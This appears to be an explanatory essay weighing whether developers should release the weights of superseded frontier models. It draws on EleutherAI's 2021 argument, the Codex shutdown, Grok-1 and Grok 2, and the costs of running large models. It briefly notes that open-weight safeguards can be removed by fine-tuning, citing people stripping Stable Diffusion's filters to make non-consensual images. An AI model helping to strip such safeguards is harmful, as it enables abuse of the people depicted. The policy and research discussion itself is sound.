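# The scientific case for releasing the weights of older frontier AI models

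## Why researchers asked for weights: EleutherAI and the Codex shutdown, 2020 to 2023

A frontier AI model is one of the most capable models available when its developer releases it. It seldom remains one for long. The developer releases a newer model, keeps the old one running for months or years, and then withdraws it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep the weights of their leading models private throughout, so withdrawal usually ends all outside use. The dispute is over whether developers should publish those weights once a newer model has replaced the old one. Publication would let outsiders examine how the old model works, repeat experiments that relied on it, and consult it as a record of how AI systems behaved. The objections are the risk of misuse and the cost of running such a large model. The question became practical when Elon Musk's company xAI released the weights of Grok-1 in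 2024, and again when OpenAI retired GPT-4 and GPT-4o, but most of the arguments come from earlier debates about open weights for models of any age.

### What weights allow that an API does not

A language model is a very long calculation that turns text into a prediction of further text. Its weights are the numbers set during training, and together with the architecture (the layout of the calculation) they determine what it computes. GPT-3, which OpenAI announced in 2020, has 175 billion weights. Most people use such a model through an API, sending text to the developer's servers and receiving text back. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) defines open weights as trained weights that anyone may download and run. It reserves "open source" for models whose developers also publish the training data and code.

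A toy model shows the difference. It receives two numbers, *a* and *b*. One internal unit computes *a* − *b* and replaces any negative result with zero. A second unit does the same with *b* − *a*. The output is the sum of the two units, which always equals the distance between the inputs. For 5 and 3, or 3 and 5, it is 2. Another model has only one unit, which computes *a* − *b* and replaces any negative result with zero. The model then doubles the result and adds *b* − *a*. The two models give the same output for every possible input, so someone who can only send inputs and read outputs cannot tell them apart, however many queries they make.

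Someone who holds the weights can quickly tell the toy model from its rival. They can read the activations, which are the intermediate values a model computes before its answer. For the inputs 5 and 3, the toy model's units hold 2 and 0. They can also change an activation and watch the output. If they force the first unit to zero, the toy model answers 0 and the rival answers −2. They can compute gradients, which measure how much the output changes when one weight changes slightly. Raising the weight between *a* and the first unit from 1 to 1.01 lifts the toy model's answer from 2 to 2.05. Fine-tuning, or further training on new examples, consists of many small weight changes like this, each in the direction that improves the answers. They can also keep the file and run the same model in ten years.

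Interpretability, the research that explains a model's behaviour from its weights and internal computations, relies on these same operations. Some developers sell limited fine-tuning through their APIs, but the customer never sees the resulting weights, and the developer can end the service whenever it wants. OpenAI closed self-serve fine-tuning to new organisations in May 2026 and will stop accepting new jobs from existing customers on 6 January 2027, according to *Deprecations*, the company's list of products it is withdrawing.

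### EleutherAI's argument of 2021

Connor Leahy, Sid Black and Leo Gao founded EleutherAI in July 2020 as a Discord chat server for people who wanted to replicate GPT-3 openly. Most early members came from outside academic machine learning. Phang, Bradley and colleagues (2022), in *EleutherAI*, recall that these members wanted the public to be able to use, study and scrutinise a model with abilities similar to GPT-3's, and did not want its dangers hidden. The volunteers released GPT-Neo and GPT-J in 2021 and GPT-NeoX-20B in early 2022. The largest of these had 20 billion weights, about a ninth as many as GPT-3.

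In 2021, EleutherAI published a short essay answering critics who had repeatedly objected that such a release was unsafe. EleutherAI took very seriously the possibility that the first transformative AI, meaning AI that changes society profoundly, would be little more than a scaled-up transformer, the network design behind GPT-3. If so, what researchers learn from present models should carry over to the dangerous ones. Some of this research requires large models, because some abilities appear only at scale. EleutherAI's example is few-shot learning, in which a model does better at a task after seeing a few worked examples in its prompt. The improvement becomes noticeable only in large models. Interpretability research also requires access to the model itself, because it cannot be done from outputs alone.

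EleutherAI based its view of the risk on experience. GPT-3 already existed and no malicious AI had taken over, so "we are quite confident that models of this scale are not world-endingly dangerous". EleutherAI argued that researchers therefore had time to do safety work before models became truly dangerous. But it said it would not release a model of unprecedented size, say a quadrillion parameters (more than five thousand times GPT-3), because no one could know what such a system might do.

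The case for releasing older models builds on this premise about risk. A model that people have used for a year or two has a track record that the newest and largest model lacks. By the time a new frontier model comes out, the world therefore already has experience with models of the previous one's scale. In 2021, EleutherAI was defending its own plan to train and release a replica of GPT-3. It did not go on to propose that OpenAI publish GPT-3 itself once a successor arrived.

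In the essay, EleutherAI argued that more than 99 per cent of the damage from GPT-3 was done when OpenAI published the paper, which revealed how simple the method was. OpenAI had estimated its lead over imitators at about six months at best, and EleutherAI listed six comparable projects that were already public, including Megatron-LM, HyperCLOVA and Wudao 2.0. EleutherAI expected the most dangerous 1 per cent of actors to cause nearly all of the harm, and thought that actors with money would get the technology even if others withheld it. It also rejected secrecy as a defence against machine-written disinformation. It compared language models to Photoshop, arguing that society adapted to doctored images without banning the software or restricting the study of it.

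### Does a harmless record show that weights are safe to release?

GPT-3's record of few reported problems comes from its use through an API, where a company can turn customers away, log what they do, limit how fast they work, and alter or withdraw the model if something goes wrong. That record is evidence about the model and these controls together, and releasing the weights removes the controls. A release also lets anyone fine-tune the model for any purpose, which few or none of the API's users could have tried. *Navigating the Open Source AI Landscape*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives the example of Stable Diffusion, an openly released image generator whose safety filters users can easily remove and which people have used to undress others virtually.

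It is hard to say how much the controls contributed. If users were getting past an API's filters all along, the record already includes a good deal of uncontrolled use, which strengthens the premise. But account bans and the power to switch the model off would still have contributed something.

The record is also short. If a model had a 22 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe in any given month, there would still be a 5 per cent chance of a year without one, so a year or two of calm cannot by itself justify much confidence. EleutherAI's conclusion was reasonable in 2021 mostly because people had seen how limited GPT-3 was. Not being "world-ending" is also a weak standard, because a model can meet it and still be useful for fraud or harassment, and nobody can recall a downloaded file when a new misuse turns up.

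EleutherAI's argument about rival projects seems the better basis for release. If a model of equal ability is already free to download, one more adds little risk, whatever its record. The open models have improved a great deal since 2021. In July 2026, Willison (2026) judged in *Oxide and Friends* that Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, could match proprietary frontier models. This supports releasing many older models, but the decision then depends on how the old model compares with the best open ones on the day of release. Being superseded isn't enough, because a developer can supersede a model that is still ahead of all the open ones. The comparison also doesn't settle whether the existing open models are safe. In October 2026, Lambert (2026) discussed with Florian Brand, in the podcast *Kimi K3.1 Pro, the new cyber reality, and Muse musings*, whether the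 two of them had been wrong about open weights and cybersecurity.

EleutherAI no longer relies on experience alone and now also works on open-weight safeguards that survive fine-tuning. In August 2025 Biderman (2025) shared coverage of Deep Ignorance, a project by EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute. Researchers removed risky material, such as information useful for making bioweapons, from the training data. The resulting safeguards are harder to bypass because the model never learned what an attacker wants to extract. This is of limited help for retired models, since the filtering has to happen before training.

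### Stella Biderman in 2023 and 2026

Stella Biderman, EleutherAI's executive director, argued for openness in a 2023 written statement to the US Senate's AI Insight Forum, *EleutherAI on AI, Innovation, and the Open Source Ecosystem*. Much of it is about research that closed models prevent. Anyone can inspect the data behind EleutherAI's models, so people can check whether their own writing is in it, and researchers can investigate whether a model is inventing something or repeating its training data. Biderman also told the forum that companies regularly suspend the accounts of researchers who test the limits of their models, and that the safety filters on commercial models do more to make them look safe than to make them safe.

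The most concrete example was Minerva, a language model for mathematical problems that Google developed in June 2022 and did not let mathematicians use. Google then worked with several academics on Baldur, a system built on top of Minerva to write formal proofs, which a computer can check. Nobody outside Google and the project ever had access to Baldur, and the academics lost theirs when the project ended. After Biderman mentioned at a National Academies workshop that EleutherAI was reproducing Minerva, a dozen academics came up to say thank you.

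Baldur shows that even a model's co-creators can be left with only their paper if a company holds the weights. It does not bear directly on superseded models, because Google never opened Minerva to the public. Biderman's statement is about closed models in general. In it, Biderman asked the Senate for public computing resources and clarity on copyright, but did not propose that companies release a model when they replace it.

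In an August 2026 podcast interview, quoted in *Stella Biderman on The Information Bottleneck* (2026), Biderman said that if the goal were to make the world as safe as possible, nobody should be developing frontier models at all, and that the way to a safer world is to make AI less agentic, or less able to act on its own. Biderman also admitted to being surprised by the recent rate of progress. But on cybersecurity, Biderman saw no reason to believe that widespread access would favour attackers over defenders in the long run, and said that giving defenders access improves security on average.

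In its 2021 essay, EleutherAI argued that models of GPT-3's scale were safe enough to study because nothing terrible had happened. Biderman's claim about cybersecurity instead allows for models that can do real damage and depends on who gains more from them. In the quoted remarks, Biderman does not say how bad the short run might be or address older models separately.

### The Codex shutdown of March 2023

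By the time Biderman addressed the Senate forum, academics had already learned how abruptly a company could withdraw a model they used for research. Codex was a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained further on computer code and had offered since 2021 as a free, limited beta. On 20 March 2023, OpenAI emailed users that it would end support for the Codex API on 23 March. The email named four models, including code-davinci-002, and told everyone to move to GPT-3.5 Turbo. Users posted it on OpenAI's forum, in a thread titled *Who is still using Codex?*

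GPT-3.5 Turbo could not fully replace Codex. One forum user pointed out that the largest Codex model accepted about 8,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), while GPT-3.5 Turbo accepted 4,096, too few for that user's prompts of more than 5,000. Another user missed the mode that let Codex insert code into the middle of a file. An experiment that depended on either feature could not run on the replacement. Willison (2023), in *OpenAI to discontinue support for the Codex API*, noted that people had also been using Codex for all sorts of purposes besides programming, and thought the three days' notice was a major strategic misstep.

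Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan tried to measure the loss to science in AI Snake Oil's *OpenAI’s policies hinder reproducible research on language models*. They searched the preprint server arXiv for computer science papers written after August 2021 with "Codex" in the abstract, and found 96. They thought this was probably an undercount, because it left out work published elsewhere and papers still in draft. It could also be an overcount, because an abstract can mention Codex without the paper's results depending on it. The count is closer to their claim that about a hundred papers had used the model than to their claim that "hundreds" would become irreproducible.

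Their main argument, which does not depend on the count, was about reproducibility, the ability of independent researchers to repeat an experiment and check its result. Small changes in a model can have large effects on its output. Suppose a paper reports that phrasing requests a certain way makes Codex write more correct programs, and a second team tries the method on GPT-3.5 and sees no improvement. The paper may be wrong, or it may be right about Codex and GPT-3.5 may respond differently. Kapoor and Narayanan argued that researchers cannot tell which without the original model.

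A failed replication can be much weaker evidence against a paper when it uses a different model. Suppose a flawed result fails to replicate 80 per cent of the time on any model, and a sound one fails 5 per cent of the time on the original model. A failure on the original model is then sixteen times as likely if the paper is flawed, and readers should take it seriously. On a different model, the sound result might fail half the time. The ratio then drops to 1.6, and readers learn almost nothing from the failure.

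"No way to know" slightly overstates the problem, because a second team can still look for errors in the original code or try the method on a dozen other models to see whether it ever works. These checks help with claims about language models in general but do little for claims about Codex in particular, such as how often it wrote insecure code. Papers that make such claims can't be verified without access to Codex.

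OpenAI partly relented within days. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote on Twitter that the company had not realised how much people liked the model and would continue to support it for researchers, as The Decoder's *OpenAI kills its Codex code model, recommends GPT3.5 instead* (2023) reported. Logan Kilpatrick, a spokesperson, defended the original decision, saying that Codex had always been free, in limited beta and heavily rate-limited. Researchers could now apply for access through OpenAI's researcher access programme. Kapoor and Narayanan objected that applicants had to fill in a form, that the company decided who counted as a researcher, and that access would last only "for a limited period of time", which OpenAI did not specify.

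Some users kept access to code-davinci-002 after its announced shutdown. OpenAI's *Outage on code-davinci-002* (2023) records a fifteen-minute fault on 2 June 2023, more than two months after the announced end, so the company was still serving the model to someone. According to Microsoft's *Azure OpenAI Service deprecated models*, Azure customers who had set up the model before 6 July 2023 could keep using it until 14 June 2024. Some users therefore had well over a year of further access, although the shutdown had been announced with three days' notice. But none of them received a copy of the model, and researchers who took up the question later had no right to access it through either company.

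Reproducibility requires lasting access to the exact model, but the Codex shutdown does not show that it requires open weights. A company could instead keep a snapshot, a fixed and dated version, available indefinitely through its API. In 2023 OpenAI maintained snapshots of its newer models for only three months, according to Kapoor and Narayanan. OpenAI has since improved its terms. It now promises at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model and three months for specialised variants, and some customers may be able to arrange dedicated capacity after the shutdown. OpenAI can still retire preview models, the nearest equivalent of the Codex beta, with about two weeks' notice.

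Longer notice gives a laboratory time to finish its own experiments, but it does not help people who want to check them afterwards. OpenAI's GPT-5 snapshot of 7 August 2025 is due to leave the API on 11 December 2026, sixteen months after its date, and a study from its final months may well be published after the model is gone. With open weights, researchers do not depend on the developer for continued access. Kapoor and Narayanan recommended that researchers prefer open models from the outset, and named BLOOM as one that would avoid the problem. They described open release as a complex question with other factors to weigh, and they did not ask OpenAI to publish the weights of Codex.

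### What the weights leave out

If OpenAI had published the weights, researchers could have rerun many of the Codex experiments, though perhaps not exactly, because an API's answers also depend on the developer's software. That software may add hidden instructions, filter the output, or apply a default level of randomness to the choice of each word, and it may run the model at a reduced numerical precision that changes some answers. In insert mode, for example, the server had to present the text before and after the gap to the model in a particular format, and without a description of that format, a researcher with the weights would have had to guess it. Results also depend on the researchers' own procedures. Biderman told the Senate forum that the same language model sometimes gets different scores on the same benchmark in different papers, and that the remedy is to publish the evaluation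 code, the training data and the experimental setup.

Training data is the larger gap. Codex learned mainly from public code on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share their work. When it solved a test problem, it might have worked out the answer or repeated a solution from GitHub. Researchers can seldom tell which from the weights alone, but they often could by searching the training data. Biderman observed in 2023 that even companies that released their final models were increasingly withholding such training details, in part because the law on copyright and AI training was unclear.

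Researchers can also learn little from final weights about how a model developed during training. EleutherAI built its Pythia models, released in 2023, to fill this gap. It published them with checkpoints (copies saved at intervals during training) and a record of the order in which the training data was used. A researcher can find the stage of training at which an ability appears and look up the data the model had just been trained on. The same work on a retired commercial model would be possible only if its developer had kept the checkpoints and data records and were willing to publish them along with the weights.

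## The release of Grok-1 and what researchers did with it, 2024 to 2026

On 17 March 2024, a year after the Codex shutdown, xAI put the weights of its commercial model Grok-1 online for anyone to download. The model has 314 billion weights, nearly twice as many as GPT-3.

### What xAI published

Grok-1 is a mixture of experts, a design in which each layer contains several sub-networks, or experts, and each token passes through only a few of them. Each of Grok-1's 64 layers has eight experts and uses two per token, so the model uses about a quarter of its weights for any one token. According to xAI's *Open Release of Grok-1* (2024), the company finished pre-training, when a model first learns to predict text, in October 2023 and released the weights from that point. Grok-1 is therefore a base model, with no training in conversation. The Grok chatbot xAI announced in November 2023 would have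 needed further training, so the released weights were a poor guide to how the chatbot behaved.

xAI chose the Apache 2.0 licence, a standard software licence that lets anyone use, change and redistribute the files, even for profit, and that xAI cannot later revoke at will. It did not publish the training data. The repository, xAI's *grok-1*, holds a single checkpoint folder, so researchers cannot follow the model's development as they can with Pythia. The announcement gave no reason for the release, scientific or otherwise.

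Grok-1 had not yet been superseded when xAI released it on 17 March 2024. The company's list of posts, SpaceXSI (2026), dates the announcement of Grok-1.5 to 28 March, eleven days later. (SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026, and the business has since used the names SpaceXAI and SpaceXSI.) xAI presumably knew at the time of the release that a replacement was close, and the practical effect was much the same as publishing an old model. But TechBriefly's *Elon Musk confirms xAI will open source Grok 3 model* (2026) goes too far in citing Grok-1 as an example of xAI opening its previous generation once newer versions have stabilised, because the dates fit that pattern only for the next release, Grok 2.

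### Reactions to the release

People who welcomed the release mostly praised its licence and scale. The programmer and blogger Simon Willison pointed out in a note published the same day, *Grok-1 code and model weights release* (2024), that the Apache licence covered both the weights and the code. Engineers at the Vector Institute, an AI research centre in Toronto, called Grok-1 the largest language model ever made public. Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models, added a fast download, according to VentureBeat's *Musk's Grok AI goes open source*.

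Willison complained that xAI had disclosed very little about the training data beyond "a large amount of text data", and that the model needed very hefty hardware. The first complaint applies to nearly every open-weight model. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none came with the data recipe required by the standard definition of open source.

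Other specialists were more interested in smaller models. Later in March 2024 the software company Databricks released DBRX, another open mixture-of-experts model. In Interconnects' *DBRX*, Nathan Lambert wrote that it had replaced Mixtral, a model by the French company Mistral with about 47 billion weights, as the best open model. He evidently did not think that Grok-1 had been the best in between. Databricks compared the two models' sizes, saying that DBRX was about 40 per cent as large as Grok-1. EleutherAI, which had argued in 2021 that researchers needed large models to study, does not appear to have issued a statement on Grok-1.

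### The Vector Institute's test

Engineers at the Vector Institute tested Grok-1 the week after its release and described the results in *xAI just released a 314B MoE model called Grok-1. So what?* (Asif, Choi and colleagues, 2024). They used MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with four options per question, but xAI's code ran so slowly that they tried only three of the exam's 57 subjects. They showed the model five worked examples before each question.

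| Model | Weights | High-school mathematics | College mathematics | Global facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT | 175 billion | 24.4% | 33% | not given |
| BLOOM | 176 billion | 27.0% | 25% | not given |
| Llama 2 | 70 billion | 35.6% | 40% | 48% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 47 billion | 38.5% | 46% | 51% |
| Grok-1 | 314 billion | 39.6% | 41% | 44% |

Asif and colleagues called the results underwhelming for a model that needed so much hardware. Grok-1 beat Mixtral by three questions on the 270-question high-school test and lost by five and seven on the other two, which have 100 questions each. Over all 470 questions, Grok-1 got 192 right, Mixtral 201 and Llama 2 184. Gaps that small could easily be due to chance, so the test does not show that Grok-1 was worse than Mixtral. But a model nearly seven times as large should have been clearly better, and in these subjects it wasn't. About two weeks after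 the release, The Decoder also reported that Grok-1 lagged behind smaller open models. It is therefore doubtful that Grok-1's performance was ever at the frontier, despite its size.

As with Codex, nobody without access to the model's training data can check whether it included the test questions, which have been public since 2020.

Asif and colleagues also gave Grok-1 the hardest prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of sentence openings that tend to draw offensive continuations, and had an automatic scoring service rate the results. The average toxicity was 0.355 for Grok-1, 0.378 for Mixtral, 0.255 for GPT-3.5 and 0.222 for GPT-4. They suggested that xAI might have intended Grok-1's toxicity, since it advertised Grok as having a rebellious streak. Their other explanation is simpler and seems better. Grok-1 is a raw base model, so it never had the later training in which developers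 usually reduce toxicity. The comparison with GPT-4 is therefore weak evidence about xAI's intentions or the chatbot that its customers used.

Neither test involved looking inside the model, so an API would have been enough for both. But xAI did not open its API to the public until November 2024, and companies seldom offer base models through an API. The weights gave outsiders access that they would otherwise have had to wait for, or might never have had.

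### What Lo and colleagues found inside the model

At least one group studied Grok-1's internals. In *A Closer Look into Mixture-of-Experts in Large Language Models*, Lo, Huang and colleagues (2024) compared Grok-1 with Mixtral and with DeepSeekMoE, a much smaller model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, to find out whether the experts in such models specialize or do much the same job. Most of the researchers worked at universities in Macau, Edinburgh, Beijing and Hong Kong.

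In each layer, a router scores the experts for the current token and picks the highest-scoring ones. If *x* is the input to the layer, the output is the sum of *g*ₙ(*x*)·*E*ₙ(*x*) over the chosen experts, where *g*ₙ(*x*) is the score of expert *n* and *E*ₙ(*x*) is its output. Each expert consists of three tables of weights. The first determines which of its neurons become active, the second sets how strongly each one responds, and the third combines the responses into an output. A Grok-1 expert has about 600 million weights, more than three times as many as a Mixtral expert and about seventy times as many as a DeepSeekMoE expert.

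In the first experiment, which used no text, Lo and colleagues wrote out each table as one long list of numbers and measured the cosine similarity between the lists of different experts in the same layer. This measure is 1 if two lists point in the same direction, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are opposite. It was mostly between 0.2 and 0.4 for Mixtral's experts and close to zero for Grok-1's and DeepSeekMoE's.

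That result could have been misleading, because the order of the neurons inside an expert is arbitrary. The toy model described earlier still computes the distance between its inputs if its two units are swapped, but comparing the units' input weights number by number before and after the swap gives a similarity of −1. Lo and colleagues therefore used a matching algorithm on several layers to reorder the neurons of each pair of experts to make them as similar as possible. The similarity for Grok-1 rose, but only to about 0.01. Searching for the best match raises the score somewhat even for unrelated weights, so the experts' weights do seem to have little in common.

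Next they ran text through the models in two stages. First, each model processed the text normally, with the router choosing experts, and the researchers saved the output of every layer. Then they went through the layers one at a time, gave each layer the saved output of the layer before it, and ran all its experts, including those the router had not chosen. This let them compare what all eight Grok-1 experts did with the same input.

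The outputs of Grok-1's experts were highly similar for every token in a short test phrase, even though their weights were nearly unrelated. Lo and colleagues called this surprising. The other two models behaved differently:

| Measurement by Lo and colleagues | Mixtral | DeepSeekMoE | Grok-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts the router chooses from, per layer | 8 | 64 | 8 |
| Similarity of expert weights | mostly 0.2 to 0.4 | near 0 | near 0 |
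| Similarity of expert outputs, short phrase | fairly low in many deep layers, often above 0.8 in the last two | mostly near 0, much higher in the last layer | high |
| Neurons active in each expert | 99.6% | 99.7% | 25.3% |

They speculated that each Grok-1 expert is large enough to learn a bit of everything, so all eight behave alike by different means. That is possible, since different weights can compute the same function, as the toy model and its rival did. But the three models also differ in their number of experts, their training and the mathematical function that switches neurons on, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of size. The outputs would also look similar if every expert added the same large component whatever the token, even if the experts differed in the smaller part that depends on the text. Researchers could test this by subtracting the average output and comparing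 what remains.

Grok-1 was also the exception to another of Lo and colleagues' findings. In Mixtral, the router usually chose the experts whose outputs had the largest norm, or overall magnitude. DeepSeekMoE showed the same pattern more weakly. Grok-1 showed no such link on the short phrase, and on longer text the relationship tended to reverse. The researchers suggested that this might be because so few of Grok-1's neurons are active, which they attributed largely to its use of the GeLU activation function instead of the SiLU function used in the other two models. They still recommended that designers consider choosing experts by norm, based on the results from the two smaller models.

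This is a good argument for giving researchers large models to study. Researchers who examined only Mixtral and DeepSeekMoE would have had no sign that the rule about norms could fail, or that experts with unrelated weights could produce such similar outputs. Scale may not have caused these exceptions, and finding out would require studying more large models with different designs.

Grok-1 also helped researchers investigate how Mixtral was trained, which Mistral had not disclosed. Lo and colleagues noticed that Mixtral's experts resembled one another and the corresponding part of Mistral 7B, an earlier model. They conjectured that Mistral had made the experts by copying that part several times and training the copies further. Grok-1 and DeepSeekMoE, whose developers said they had trained them from scratch, supported the conjecture because the experts within each model had near-zero similarity.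 Weights can therefore reveal something about a model's history that its developer has not disclosed, although a comparison of three models is far from proof.

There is less evidence on Grok-1 than on the other two models, Mixtral and DeepSeekMoE. The short phrase had only six tokens for Grok-1, and the longer text was ten passages from Wikipedia articles, about 1,100 tokens in total. Lo and colleagues repeated the work on Mixtral and DeepSeekMoE with about 538,000 more tokens of encyclopedia text, mathematics problems and computer code, and got matching results. They left out Grok-1 because they lacked the computing power, so they could not check the study's most surprising result on more text. Grok-1's weights are still available under the same licence, and anyone with the hardware can run the missing experiments.

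By September 2026, more than 52,000 GitHub users had starred, or bookmarked, the Grok-1 code, more than had starred any other SpaceXAI project. The company had last updated the code in August 2024. Stars are a sign of curiosity but weak evidence of how many people ran the model.

### Grok 2 and the promise of Grok 3

xAI's second release was of a model that it had clearly superseded. It had announced Grok-2 in August 2024, Grok 3 in February 2025 and Grok 4 in July 2025. In August 2025 it published weights that Musk described on X as those of Grok 2.5, "our best model last year", and Musk added that Grok 3 would follow in about six months, as Deccan Chronicle's *Elon Musk’s xAI Open-Sources Grok 2.5* reported. The quoted post gives a timetable for releasing old models, but no scientific reason for doing so.

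xAI's download page for the model, *Grok 2*, calls it Grok 2, "a model trained and used at xAI in 2024". The company's list of posts has no announcement of a Grok 2.5. The name matters a good deal to anyone who wants to repeat an experiment from 2024, because xAI may have served several versions that year and the page does not identify which one this is.

xAI released Grok 2 after its later training, so it should be closer than Grok-1 to what customers used. But the European Open Source AI Index's *Grok 2* lists no base-model weights, training data or training code. Without the base model, researchers cannot compare Grok 2 before and after the later training to see what changed. They also cannot compare it with Grok-1 on equal terms, because Grok-1 was released as a base model.

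Grok 2's licence is much more restrictive than Apache 2.0. The version xAI (2025) last updated on 4 November 2025 permits research and non-commercial use, and commercial use by those who follow the company's usage policy. It forbids using the model, or text it produces, to "train, create, or improve" other general-purpose AI models, though people may fine-tune Grok 2 itself. The ban was already in place at the August release, according to The Decoder's *xAI has released Grok 2 as an open model*. The engineer Tim Kellogg described such terms as anti-competitive.

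Most interpretability work would be allowed, but the ban could cover research that leads to new designs. After studying Grok-1 and the other two models, Lo and colleagues trained six small language models to test a suggestion about how many experts each layer should have. On a strict reading, the Grok 2 licence would forbid a similar experiment based on a study of Grok 2. The licence is also inconsistent, since under a later clause it places no restrictions on the use of outputs. A cautious university lawyer might well advise against such an experiment.

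xAI's licence for Grok 2 is also revocable, and it ends at once if the user breaks its terms or joins a lawsuit claiming that the model infringes a copyright. The user must then delete every copy. For anyone who obeys these terms, a download therefore does not guarantee lasting access. Grok-1's users have no such worry.

Grok 3 should have followed in about February 2026. TechBriefly reported that Musk answered "Yes" on X that month when asked whether xAI would open it. In July 2026, Daily News' *Community questions Elon Musk's missed timeline for open-sourcing Grok 3*, a summary of a Reddit discussion, described the model as still unreleased. That is a weak source, but xAI's own pages are consistent with it. The company's GitHub account held no Grok 3 weights in September, and its list of posts up to 11 November does not mention a release. This evidence is not conclusive, because xAI had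 put Grok 2 on Hugging Face without announcing it in a post. The company did publish the code of Grok Build, its programming tool, in July, but that is software for running a model and contains no weights.

There is no sign that xAI had released the weights of Grok 3 by early December 2026, about ten months after the promised date. The company cannot be waiting for a successor, because it has released several since Grok 4, most recently Grok 4.7 in September 2026.

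## The cost of running large models, and ways to share it, 2024 to 2026

Anyone can download Grok-1, but few university laboratories own a machine that can run it. Superseded frontier models tend to be large because their developers built them to lead the field and had enough hardware to run them. Most laboratories that can easily afford to run one belong to companies with better models of their own. An academic on a fixed budget will often learn more from a newer open model that is smaller and stronger. If so, releasing an old model's weights does little for science and may not justify even a small risk of misuse. Sam Altman has remarked that GPT-4 is too big to be useful. Lo and colleagues and the Vector Institute's engineers both had to cut their tests of Grok-1 short, which lends some support to this objection to release.

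### What it costs to run Grok-1

The memory needed to hold a model's weights is roughly the number of weights times the bytes per weight. Grok-1 has 314 billion weights, so it needs about 314 GB at 8 bits (one byte) per weight and 628 GB at 16 bits. A common research machine has eight GPUs, the chips that run most AI models, with 80 GB of memory each, or 640 GB in all. At 16 bits, Grok-1 just fits, leaving 12 GB for activations, which is enough only for short texts or small batches. At 8 bits, about half the memory stays free, but rounding the weights changes some of the model's answers.

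The mixture-of-experts design reduces calculation but not the memory required. The router picks two of a layer's eight experts only when a token arrives, and the next token may need two others, so the machine has to hold all of them. If the router spread its choices evenly, the chance that a given expert was still unused after 20 tokens would be 0.75 to the power of 20, or about 0.3 per cent. One short sentence would therefore use all but one or two of Grok-1's 512 experts.

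Renting such a machine is cheaper than the objection suggests. In October 2026, Lambda rented out eight-GPU machines with H100s, a standard 80 GB GPU, for $3.99 an hour per GPU, or about $32 an hour for the whole machine, according to IntuitionLabs. Amazon's cloud service, AWS, charged $55 an hour for a similar machine without a reservation. Many customers pay less than list price. *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (EconoTimes, 2026) gives an index of actual deals that works out to about $22 an hour for eight GPUs.

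Lo and colleagues could not afford to run all of Grok-1's experts on a further 538,000 tokens, and that experiment is a fair test case. A model does about two arithmetic operations per weight for each token, so the experiment would take about 3.4 × 10¹⁷ operations. Eight H100s working at only 5 per cent of their rated speed would finish in under 20 minutes, including the ordinary run that has to come first. Getting the code to work would take far longer. Forty hours of rental, most of it spent on failed attempts, would cost about $1,280 at Lambda's price and $2,200 at Amazon's. Many research groups could pay that, though a student without a grant probably couldn't.

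Fine-tuning is much more expensive. The usual method stores gradients and running averages alongside the weights, which takes about 16 bytes per weight, or 5,000 GB for Grok-1. That would nearly fill eight machines, which together cost $255 an hour. Researchers can avoid most of this cost by training a small add-on and leaving the original weights unchanged, but then they can't study what full retraining does to the model.

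Waiting will not necessarily make GPUs cheaper to rent. Lambda charged $2.99 per GPU-hour in 2025, a quarter less than it charges now, and SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reported a 40 per cent rise in H100 rental prices in the spring of 2026.

### Reading the weights without running the model

Some research needs hardly any of this hardware. Lo and colleagues did not have to run Grok-1 to compare the weights of its experts. One expert takes up about 1.2 GB at 16 bits, so a laptop with a large external drive can load two, compare them and move on to the next pair.

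A single GPU could even run the model on a fixed text, though slowly, because the weights do not all have to be loaded at once. A researcher can load the first layer, pass the whole text through it, save the results, and then load the second layer in its place. One layer of Grok-1 is about 10 GB at 16 bits. Each layer outputs 6,144 numbers per token, so the saved results for 538,000 tokens take up less than 7 GB.

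The method becomes impractical when the model has to generate text, because each new token depends on the one before and the machine must go through all 64 layers again for each one. Fetching only the chosen experts from a drive that reads 5 GB a second would take about half a minute per token, or most of an hour for a 100-token answer. Cost is therefore a strong objection to studies of long conversations, but a weak one to studies of the weights themselves or of the model's response to a given text.

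### Do researchers study the large models they already have?

Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues (2024), in *NNsight and NDIF*, found that most researchers had not moved to the strongest open models as these appeared, which suggests that cost may have been an obstacle. They collected 184 interpretability papers from the references of a review of the field, and looked up how well the largest open model in each paper did on MMLU, the multiple-choice exam that the Vector Institute used on Grok-1. Of the papers published since February 2023, 60.6 per cent studied models that scored below 40 per cent, where guessing would score 25 per cent, although stronger open models were available by then. In 2019 and 2020, the median open model was 2.7 times as large as the median model in the papers. By 2024, it was 10.3 times as large.

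Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues suggested that engineering and infrastructure might be part of the reason researchers used weaker models. They had built a service to remove those barriers, so they had some interest in finding them. Cost can't be the whole explanation, because some strong models were small. Mistral 7B, released in September 2023, scored about 60 per cent and fits on a single GPU. Researchers who chose a weaker model after that were not short of memory. Some had presumably started their projects before it came out. Others may have preferred small models because these are easier to analyse, or may have wanted to build on earlier findings about GPT-2. The sample also has weaknesses, since it comes from one review's reference list and some of the exam scores are estimates based on model size.

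The survey shows that publishing a model's weights is not enough to get it studied, so a retired frontier model may not attract dozens of interpretability papers.

### One copy for many researchers

Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues built the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), a service at Northeastern University in Boston. It keeps large open models loaded on shared machines and lets outsiders experiment on the models' internals.

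A typical experiment is activation patching, in which a researcher copies activations from one run of a model into another to see which of them carry a piece of information. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, completes "The Louvre is located in the city of" with "Paris". The researcher then replaces the activations for "Louvre" at one layer with those for the last token of "Colosseum" in a similar sentence. The answer changes to "Rome", so the activations at that point evidently carry information about which building is meant.

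On NDIF, the researcher writes this experiment on a laptop using a free software library called NNsight. The library records the instructions as a graph, which lists the operations and where each one attaches to the model's calculation, and sends the graph to the server. The server runs the model with those operations inserted and returns only the values the researcher asked to keep. The changes last only for that run, so they don't affect the next user. The same method works for computing gradients and training small add-ons.

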